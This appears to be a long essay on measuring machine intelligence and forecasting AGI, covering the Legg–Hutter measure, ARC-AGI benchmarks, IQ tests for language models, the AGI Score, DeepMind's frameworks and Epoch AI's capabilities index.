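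In the invented example, suppose a second language describes the hidden-pattern game in 1 bit and the left-button game in 3:

| Agent | Score in first language | Score in second language |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Plays only the hidden-pattern game well | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Learns all three games | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The two specialists swap ranks, although neither behaves differently. The broad learner still ranks first, which suggests that generality makes an agent's ranking somewhat less sensitive to an odd choice of language.

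That protection has limits. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer could run, however stupid, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is. It starts out favouring the simple ones, updates on its observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can outscore AIXI on the reference machine it was built on, but Leike and Hutter also showed that an AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can score close to the minimum on another. The machine can be chosen to make AIXI nearly certain from the start that any departure from one fixed routine would end all reward forever, so it never tries anything else and never learns that it was wrong.

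Legg accepts both problems. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said the reference machine was "a free parameter" and an unresolved part of the work. He suggested choosing one that emphasises the kinds of environments people live in, which would also give more weight to hospitals and laboratories. But somebody would then have to decide which environments resemble ours, and the measure was originally attractive because it needed no such decision.

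A third objection is to giving simpler environments more weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that when several hypotheses fit the data, we should prefer the simplest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects this justification for the weighting. I expect many forecasters to agree, since employers don't pay more for simple tasks.

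The fourth objection is that the measure equates intelligence with collecting reward. An agent that understands a game perfectly but would rather do something else gets the same score as one that understands nothing. A definition of intelligence ought to separate ability from motivation, and this one can't. The flaw is excusable in a test, because any test has to give its subject something to aim for, and IQ tests also depend on people trying.

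### Sampling the environments

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness, a computer scientist then at the University of Alberta, replaced the infinite sum with a sample. They picked a very small programming language as the reference machine and generated programs in it at random. Short programs turn up more often than long ones this way, so the sample favoured simple environments and Legg and Veness didn't have to calculate K. Each agent played in thousands of these environments for a fixed number of rounds, and its score was its average reward.

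The agents were simple learning programs, and the ranking broadly matched what researchers already believed about them, which shows that a version of the measure can work as a test. Comparing machines with people proved harder. In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a related test to human volunteers and to Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, and the two did about equally well, though nobody thinks Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. Random simple environments leave people little chance to use what they know about the world. A forecaster who relied on these scores would have placed human-level AI decades in the past.

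### One continuum from AGI to the theoretical limit

The measure reappears in the 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues, whose fourteen authors include Legg and Hutter. They use it to place three kinds of system on one scale. AGI, which they set at the level of the median person, is the lowest. Superintelligence is well above it, and AIXI, which they call Universal AI, is at the top. Computers can only approximate AIXI, so increasingly capable superintelligences could approach the top without reaching it. A system that matched human experts in every field but didn't surpass them would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

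They give none of these points a number and describe their use of the score as "not literal". For their purposes, the gap between AGI and superintelligence only has to be large. AIXI, at the top end, is a method of learning, so it would be unfair to compare it with a language model that has already read much of the internet. It is fairer to compare AIXI with the model's design and training method, or to compare the trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same data. A specialised system can still beat AIXI on a narrow benchmark.

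Genewein and colleagues make superintelligence more concrete by comparing it to tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence would have to outperform such a group reliably, on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If the group had 20,000 members, the machine would have about one year to outperform 200,000 person-years of expert work.

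The 2010 limit deals with the moving target described in the opening section. Without it, a large enough group with modern computers could in principle build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence performs as well alone as with a large group of humans helping it. They rejected it partly because it is so demanding and partly because people would wrongly conclude that such a system made humans obsolete.

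This threshold is much clearer than "greatly exceeds", but nobody can run the comparison because the group is imaginary. The closest available test is whether AI can solve problems that real research fields failed to solve. AI has now solved some of these, including the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Solving it arguably counts as outperforming the group on one problem. A superintelligence would have to do the same on virtually all problems, including those whose answers can't be checked by proof.

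Genewein and colleagues give no date for superintelligence. They say AGI may come within reach "perhaps within the next decade or less", but may also take longer than a few years. If the trends of the past decade last for another, effective compute will grow by a factor of ten billion. They do not know how much this would improve capabilities. Capabilities might grow exponentially along with compute, or each equal improvement might need many times more compute than the last. They consider it possible that AI development will accelerate, and equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by about 2030.

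One argument from Genewein and colleagues suggests that the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. Companies could run millions of copies of a human-level system, each much faster than a person, and they find it hard to see how this would fall short of superintelligence. Their threshold for superintelligence compares the machine with an organisation, so a well-run organisation of machines would count. Whether the copies could cooperate well enough is an open question, and more compute alone would not settle it.

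The continuum provides an ordering and describes a feat that can serve as a threshold. It gives no score for any current system and therefore no rate of progress, so forecasters cannot extrapolate from it.

### What Legg extrapolated

Legg therefore had to base his own forecast on something else. He explained the forecast in a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. For ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and in the post he gave a full probability distribution. The most likely year was still 2025, the mean was 2028, and he put a 90 per cent probability on AGI arriving between 2018 and 2036.

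He extrapolated only one trend, the speed of the world's fastest supercomputers over fifty years. He expected them to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. From this he concluded that computing power was unlikely to limit progress toward AGI and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms.

He relied on judgement for the algorithms. Leading neuroscientists told him that within ten years they would understand how the brain learns from rewards. They knew much less about the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and he doubted that neuroscience would help with it soon. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex within ten years. The forecast does not use his own definition of intelligence, published two years earlier. Like Moravec's and Kurzweil's, it is a hardware forecast, but with a guess about software added.

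The hardware part was nearly right. The fastest supercomputer of 2020 reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the first to pass 10¹⁸ on the same speed test did so in 2022. The guess about software was also partly right. Large networks that learn by prediction became the core of AI at about the time he expected, though the transformer was not among the designs he listed.

At the end of 2011 he added an intermediate prediction. He expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, sound, movement and language, and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 separate programs could do most of these things. The closest match in a single system was DeepMind's Gato, which appeared in 2022, about three years late, and could play video games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm.

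Carl Shulman, commenting on the 2009 post, thought Legg's range was too narrow and asked why he was so sure that people with similar expertise who disagreed with him were wrong. Legg replied that very few people followed neuroscience, AI and computing trends together, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted this was probably a biased sample. In 2011 he gave an interviewer a wider range, with a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 (originally the mean of his distribution) and 90 per cent by 2050.

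In September 2026 Legg still gave a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, had announced that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Legg, who had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny the arrival of AGI when it came, disagreed and doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition.

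Legg has become clearer about how he will decide whether AGI has arrived. He told Patel that he would want a system to match people on a very broad set of tests. He would then want critics to search for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine can't. If they failed to find one, he would accept that AGI had probably arrived. The result would depend on how hard the critics looked, but people could apply this test, unlike the Legg–Hutter measure. His forecast of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028 is compatible with it arriving in 2027 or in 2040, so the end of 2028 will not settle whether he was right.

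### Chollet's alternative

Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because designers can buy skill. Given enough practice data, or enough knowledge built in by its programmers, a system can become excellent at a task and still be helpless when the task changes. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, his formula is:

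*intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)*

The difficulty of generalising reflects how different the task is from anything the system has practised. Prior knowledge is what the system had before it started, and experience is what it has learned from since. Suppose, in invented units, that two programs start with 2 units of prior knowledge and reach a skill of 0.8 at a new card game with a difficulty of 10. The first needs 2 units of experience, so it scores 0.8 × 10 / (2 + 2) = 2. The second needs 38, so it scores 0.8 × 10 / (2 + 38) = 0.2. The first is ten times as intelligent by this definition, even though both play equally well.

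The Legg–Hutter measure would give full credit to an agent whose designer had built in all the answers, while Chollet's formula penalises such an agent. However, Chollet also defined his quantities in terms of the shortest possible programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. For practical use, he offered a test on which prior knowledge and practice should help as little as possible.

### The ARC-AGI tests

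The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, such as every enclosed area turning yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Each puzzle uses a different rule, and the solver needs only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, basic geometry and the idea of an object. He kept some puzzles secret so that nobody could train on them.

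ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, which often interact. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the player has to explore, guess the goal, work out how the game behaves and then plan. It compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed.

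| Version | Human results | Early AI results | Later AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Average of 64% on the public evaluation puzzles | 21% in 2020 | 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Average of 60%; at least two people solved every puzzle | About 3% at launch | 91.25% in December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | People can solve every game | Below 1% at launch | 81.2% or 100% in December 2026, depending on the setup |

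For five years ARC-AGI-1 seemed to expose a serious weakness in language models. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o only about 5 per cent in 2024, although GPT-4o was far better than GPT-3 at almost everything else. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had included many of the public puzzles in o3's training data, which would count as experience under Chollet's definition.

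The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 per cent a year later, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25 per cent. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that this score came from the hidden puzzles. If scores kept rising by 67 points a year, the winner would reach 100 per cent within about seven weeks, and the benchmark could no longer measure improvement.

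These competition systems run offline on modest hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, using four graphics cards for twelve hours. It used an open language model that Frieder compressed to fit on the cards. Several copies of the model wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle, and another copy checked and revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many separate improvements rather than a single breakthrough.

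### Skill without the denominator

All these percentages measure skill, the numerator of Chollet's formula, and leave out the denominator. Frieder's language model had learned from an enormous amount of text before it was given its first puzzle, and its score does not reflect this. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task as a measure of efficiency, but that cost covers only solving the puzzles, not what the system learned beforehand.

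Some much smaller systems might do better on the full formula. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on only about a thousand puzzles. The network scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that has no neural network and searches for short rules that explain the examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. The program had almost no training data, but it did have hand-made knowledge about grids, which counts as prior knowledge.

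Nobody has calculated the denominator in Chollet's definition for any of these systems, so we can't say which is the most intelligent by that definition. The companies building the largest models compete on score, but ranking the systems by efficiency could easily reverse the order.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring efficiency, because it counts the actions a player needs to learn each game. ARC Prize found that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Counting actions makes ARC-AGI-3 one of the few tests that can measure performance above the human level, though only until a system finds the shortest possible solution.

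ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and 99.9 per cent with an alternative that preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) retain the model's reasoning and condense long histories.

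By December the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with the alternative, according to Faisal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2 per cent. OpenAI's standard score rose by 7.6 points between September and December. At that pace, gaining the 37 points that separated Astra's two scores on the same day would take about fifteen months. Anyone extrapolating from ARC-AGI-3 scores would first have to decide which setup shows what the model can do. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, but people playing the games are allowed to remember their earlier reasoning.

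### Whether the scores moved anyone's forecast

Chollet had long argued that language models were a detour on the way to AGI. When o3 scored far higher than earlier models on ARC-AGI-1, he called the result an important and surprising advance, but denied that o3 was AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In 2025 he said he had shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five. He did so because the new reasoning models could adapt to problems they had not seen before, which was the ability he had designed the test to detect, but he did not derive the five-year figure from the test scores.

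The much larger jump of 2026 had less visible effect. Legg kept his date after Astra's near-perfect result. Brockman and Huang declared that AGI had arrived, but they cited Astra's abilities in general. All three were judging the same model, so they disagreed about what counts as AGI, which a puzzle score could not have resolved.

ARC Prize doesn't treat a perfect score as AGI either. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and describes its tests as a measure of how far AI systems remain from that. When AI systems master one version, the foundation looks for something people still do better and builds the next version around it. ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

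AI systems have scored above 85 per cent on each new version of ARC-AGI sooner after its launch. They took five years on ARC-AGI-1, less than two years on ARC-AGI-2 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3 with the more generous setup. A statistical index can use ARC-AGI as one measure among many, but forecasting AGI from these tests alone would also require knowing how many versions are still to come. ARC Prize will only know that number when it can no longer devise a new version.

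## Intelligence measured by human ability tests

Chollet wrote new puzzles and measured how people and machines did on them. Other researchers have given machines the tests that psychologists wrote for people. Decades of data show how people perform on these tests, so a forecaster can compare a machine with people without guessing how much computing a brain does. The simplest version of this approach is to give a language model an IQ test. *A Definition of AGI* scores ten abilities separately and adds up the scores, and one of its authors has used the total to forecast when AGI will arrive.

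### IQ scores for machines

People gave machines IQ scores before today's language models existed. TOP500's *Study Ranks Google as Most Intelligent AI* reports that researchers scored Google's AI, presumably its search engine, at 26.5 in 2014 and 47.28 in 2016. On the same scale, the average six-year-old scored 55.5 and the average 18-year-old 97. At that pace, Google's search engine would have matched the average 18-year-old around 2021. It did improve, but nobody would say it was as intelligent as an adult.

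Many of the published scores for language models come from Maxim Lott of the website TrackingAI. He uses the Mensa Norway test, which has 35 puzzles in which the solver completes a grid of shapes. In a March 2024 post, *AIs ranked by IQ*, Lott explains that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly but misread the pictures, so he described each puzzle in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could have drawn it. GPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers, which corresponds to an IQ of about 85.

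Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. Its successor, o3, scored 136 in April 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150 in 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*.

The engineer and investor Ryan Shea built a broader measure, the website AI IQ, which VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) describes. It uses twelve benchmarks in four areas, which are abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic subjects. It converts each score to an implied IQ using curves that Shea calibrated by hand, then averages the four areas. On this scale, GPT-4-turbo scored about 75 in October 2023 and GPT-5.5 scored about 136 in May 2026, a gain of roughly 24 points a year.

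A forecaster would now need only a threshold, and one is available. *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*, a page on a commentator's website, lists a 2023 test suite for superintelligence "at and above IQ 180". With Shea's figures, the formula from the opening section gives:

*May 2026 + (180 − 136) / 24 ≈ early 2028*

This date means very little. On the bell curve, about one person in 20 million has an IQ of 180 or higher, which is about 400 people alive today, so a machine that reached 180 would not greatly exceed human performance. The trend also depends partly on Shea's scoring choices. He decided how many IQ points each benchmark result gave, and he capped the easier benchmarks so that they could not lift a score above 100. Different conversions to IQ points would have produced a different yearly gain from the same test results.

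### Why the same score means less for a machine

The Mensa Norway test is public, so models may have seen its questions and answers in training. To check for this, Lott wrote a second set of puzzles and kept them offline. o3 scored 116 on these, 20 points lower than on the public test. That moves it from the top 1 per cent of people to the top 15 per cent. Exposure to the public test probably inflated o3's score, but the improvement was real. TechRadar's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* reports that no AI had scored above 90 on that scale a year earlier.

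Puzzles described in words are also a different test, because the description does part of the solver's work by identifying the shapes and their positions. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a similar test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, when given the puzzles as text instead of images. The top ten models in Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) all worked from text. The best, o3, scored 135, while the version of GPT-4o that worked from images scored 63. By the following year, the leading models had largely closed this gap. In Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026), the version of GPT-5.4 Pro that works from images is tied for first place with a score of 145.

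The norms pose a subtler problem, because a high score on 35 puzzles suggests that a person is good at many other things, but a machine's abilities need not go together in the same way. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 had scored below 1 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. AI IQ put the same generation of models at around 130, and a person with that IQ would not be helpless at games that ordinary people can work out. The IQ scores could not have revealed this weakness, which newer models have largely overcome.

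### Ten abilities from one theory

*A Definition of AGI* addresses this problem by testing many abilities instead of using one as a proxy for the rest. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. The theory places the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering a sequence of digits, at the bottom.

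*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how the broad abilities became a test for machines. One standard list has sixteen of these abilities. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and forms ten from the rest. Each of the ten counts for 10 per cent of an AGI Score. A system that scores 100 per cent matches a well-educated adult and counts as AGI.

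| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to understanding long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar puzzles, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
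| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

*A Definition of AGI* describes each task and gives examples rather than setting a fixed exam, and graders use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train a model to pass, but two careful graders can reach different total scores.

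Long-term memory storage is the weakest ability. Typical tasks are recalling what somebody discussed yesterday and continuing to apply a correction received last week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 could do neither, because such models stop learning when training ends. Developers work around the problem by putting a lot of text into the model's working memory at the start of each session. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that this one takes too much computation and becomes too unreliable for work that builds up over days or weeks.

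*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, counts it in this definition's favour that psychologists settled the list of abilities before anyone argued about AGI, so nobody could have chosen them to suit a favourite model. But it also points out that people still had to choose how to adapt the tests and how to weight them. For instance, the sixteen-ability list treats memory storage and retrieval as one ability, while the AGI Score separates them, as newer versions of the theory do. If they were combined, leaving nine equally weighted abilities, GPT-5 would score 61 per cent instead of 57.

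Other choices of domains and weights matter far more. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) draws five domains from the same theory and gives half the total weight to sensing and movement. A system with no body would score 50 per cent even if it were flawless at everything else. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable.

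### A forecast from the AGI Score

In an October 2025 essay with Laura Hiscott, Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, estimated a 50 per cent chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. His estimates imply that if no such model has been released by the end of 2028, there is a 60 per cent chance of one in the following two years.

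Khoja and Hiscott judged how large an advance would be needed on each ability where GPT-5 lost points, rather than extrapolating the total score. The smallest kind of advance was ordinary engineering, the next a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, and the largest a change as fundamental as the transformer. They put nearly every gap in the first group. On a set of spatial reasoning tasks, GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent fifteen months later, while people average 88.9 per cent. At that rate, a model would match people by about June 2026. The evidence was weaker for some other abilities. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible, and Khoja and Hiscott simply expected general progress to help.

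They thought only memory storage needed a breakthrough and called it the most uncertain gap. A model with no points for storage can score at most 90 per cent, so it can't pass 95. Khoja's dates are therefore largely a guess about when AI systems will be able to learn continually.

Extending the score's past growth in a straight line gives nearly the same answer as Khoja's judgement. The score rose 30 points between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-5's in August 2025, or about 12.5 points a year. At that pace it would reach 95 in the late summer of 2028. This is weak support for Khoja's judgement because a line fits any two points perfectly. Many of the points gained came from adding images and sound, which a company can do only once, and none came from memory storage.

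Khoja later reposted the essay with a note, included in AI Frontiers' copy of *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, saying that the latest models had made him more confident. He kept the same dates and probabilities. But nobody seems to have published an AGI Score for any 2026 model, and the official page for *A Definition of AGI* still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Without new scores, outsiders can't tell whether the forecast is on course. *A Definition of AGI* also predicted that a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year of October 2025, which has held in the sense that nobody has reported one.

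The closest public evidence on memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which players have to carry what they learn from one level to the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes this as continual learning. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly when its reasoning was preserved, which shows that it could learn within a session. To earn points for storage, a system would also have to retain what it learned a week later, in a different session.

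### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind has proposed two frameworks that rank systems by how many people they outperform. The first was *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, summarised in DeepLearning.AI's *AGI Defined*. A Level 1 system matches or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. Systems at Levels 2, 3 and 4 outperform 50, 90 and 99 per cent of skilled people, and a system at Level 5, which Morris and colleagues call "artificial superintelligence", outperforms all of them.

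"Levels of AGI" rated narrow systems separately from general ones. In 2023, it put AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, at Level 5 for that one task, and ChatGPT at Level 1 among general systems. The paper didn't specify which tasks a general system must perform, so no one could calculate a level. It called for a benchmark that people would keep adding to.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at DeepMind list ten abilities. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list omits speed because it depends partly on hardware, but the researchers want testers to measure it as well.

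Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Each system would receive a percentile for each of ten faculties, with no overall score. A system above the median on all ten would probably perform well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty, but they would want further checks because no sample includes everything people can do.

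Most people would fail these standards, which are harder than they sound. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. They are related, so the true share is larger, but still less than half. A system that passed would be more evenly capable than a typical human.

| Framework | Compares machines with | Highest result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
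| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | 100%, which is human level | Khoja: 50% chance of passing 95% by the end of 2028 |
| *Levels of AGI* | Skilled people | Better than all of them | None |
| Burnell and colleagues | A sample of adults with secondary education | Better than everyone in the sample | None |

DeepMind's 2026 framework can't yet produce a trend, because many of the tests it needs don't exist. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced Google's public competition to fill these gaps.

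### Whether the human list suits machines

Psychologists identify abilities by correlating differences between people, so this method can't detect an ability that everyone has to about the same degree. A machine might lack such an ability. For example, Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI system can produce wildly different results when given the same task several times. Human ability tests have no category for this inconsistency because people are seldom so erratic.

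Abilities that go together in people don't always go together in machines, so a machine's score on one can be a poor guide to its score on another. A person who could never form lasting memories would know very little, because people acquire knowledge by storing it. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for memory storage, because it absorbed its knowledge during training and then stopped learning.

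There is a good case for using the list to test for AGI. If AGI means matching people, testers should check what people can do, whether or not abilities group the same way in machines. But a forecaster also needs to know whether progress on one ability implies progress on the others, which human data can't show. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* points to an essay by Gabriel Alfour, another co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, in which he argues that AI has no coherent IQ or general factor. Testing that claim requires scores from many machines.

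Suppose that a system knows five times as much as the AGI Score requires for full marks, earns full marks on eight other abilities, and stores no new memories:

| How to combine the ten results | Score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with each ability capped at 100% | 90% | Close to AGI |
| Average, with no cap | 130% | Well beyond human level |
| Lowest of the ten | 0% | Nowhere near AGI |

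The same conflict appears in the real scores. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 the average rose by 30 points while the lowest score stayed at zero, so a forecaster using the lowest score would have had no trend to extend. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the average because a high score in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. *A Definition of AGI* raises the same concern about a system that scores 90 per cent overall but has no memory storage, which it compares to a person with amnesia. It recommends publishing all ten scores.

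A system's lowest score is too harsh a standard to use alone. A deaf person might score near zero on auditory processing and still be generally intelligent. How much a weakness matters depends on the work. A system without lasting memory can answer a medical question as well as one with it, but it can't learn a job over six months. Khoja and Hiscott suggest that a system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link", yet their forecast uses the average, so a model could pass their 95 per cent threshold with half marks for memory storage.

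The definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all domains, is closer to the lowest score than to the average.

### Above the well-educated adult

The AGI Score has a maximum of 100 per cent, so two systems could both score 100 while one was barely at human level and the other far beyond it. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, and a model that solved problems no mathematician could solve would get the same ten points. *A Definition of AGI* defines superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, and assigns it no score. Even if Khoja's forecast is exactly right, it gives no date for superintelligence.

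DeepMind's percentiles reach a little higher but have the same limit. A system slightly better than the best person in the sample and one a thousand times better would both outperform 100 per cent of people. A system would reach Level 5, the only superhuman level in *Levels of AGI*, by slightly outperforming the best skilled people, without having to greatly exceed them.

IQ seems more promising because the bell curve has no upper end. Canary Institute extends the scale by counting how many people can match a machine at mathematics. In July 2026 AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. About one American in 8 million achieves that, which corresponds to a "Math IQ" of 177. But the count depends on the contest's rules as well as on talent. Making the US team corresponds to 170 because the team has six places. With twelve places,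 the figure would fall to about 168 without any change in people's mathematical ability.

The size of the human population also limits how high this method can measure. With about 8 billion people alive, the rarest possible ability is one in 8 billion, an IQ of roughly 195.

Canary Institute relays a proposal for testing machines beyond that point. A system would count as superintelligent if it could write a test that no human expert could pass, even with existing tools, but whose answers people could easily check. Readers pointed out that such questions can be trivial to make. For example, an ordinary computer can scramble a random number with a one-way function, and the task can be to find the original, which nobody can work out but anyone can verify. Canary Institute expects that testers will still be able to compare AI systems with one another for a while longer.

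## Intelligence as a common factor in benchmark scores

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI systems' scores without using human norms. If models that are good at mathematics are also good at programming and general knowledge, one number can summarise most of their scores, and a forecaster can extrapolate that number's growth. Epoch AI, which also produced the "direct approach" forecast, publishes the best-known such number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

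### How the index joins different tests

A saturated benchmark can't separate good models from excellent ones, and Epoch AI points out that a very hard benchmark can't separate bad models from terrible ones, because both score zero. Any one benchmark is therefore useful for only a short stretch of AI's progress.

Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the same idea to AI models and whole benchmarks:

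*score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))*

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 1 and the model is one unit above the difficulty, it scores:

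*σ(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.37 = 73%*

A model whose capability is two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88 per cent, rising to 95 at three units and 98 at four. The first unit above the difficulty adds 23 percentage points and the fourth adds three, though both are equal gains in capability.

Capability is latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly. To see how the method recovers it, take three invented models and three invented benchmarks, all with a slope of 1:

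| | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Inferred capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 27% | not tested | 2 |
| Model B | not tested | 73% | 27% | 4 |
| Model C | not tested | not tested | 50% | 5 |
| **Inferred difficulty** | **0** | **3** | **5** | |

Model A is two units above the easy test and one below the medium test, so the medium test is three units harder than the easy one. Model B links the medium test to the hard one in the same way. Model C is therefore three units ahead of Model A, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that Model A would score 5 per cent on the hard test, which someone could check. Real scores are never this consistent, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together.

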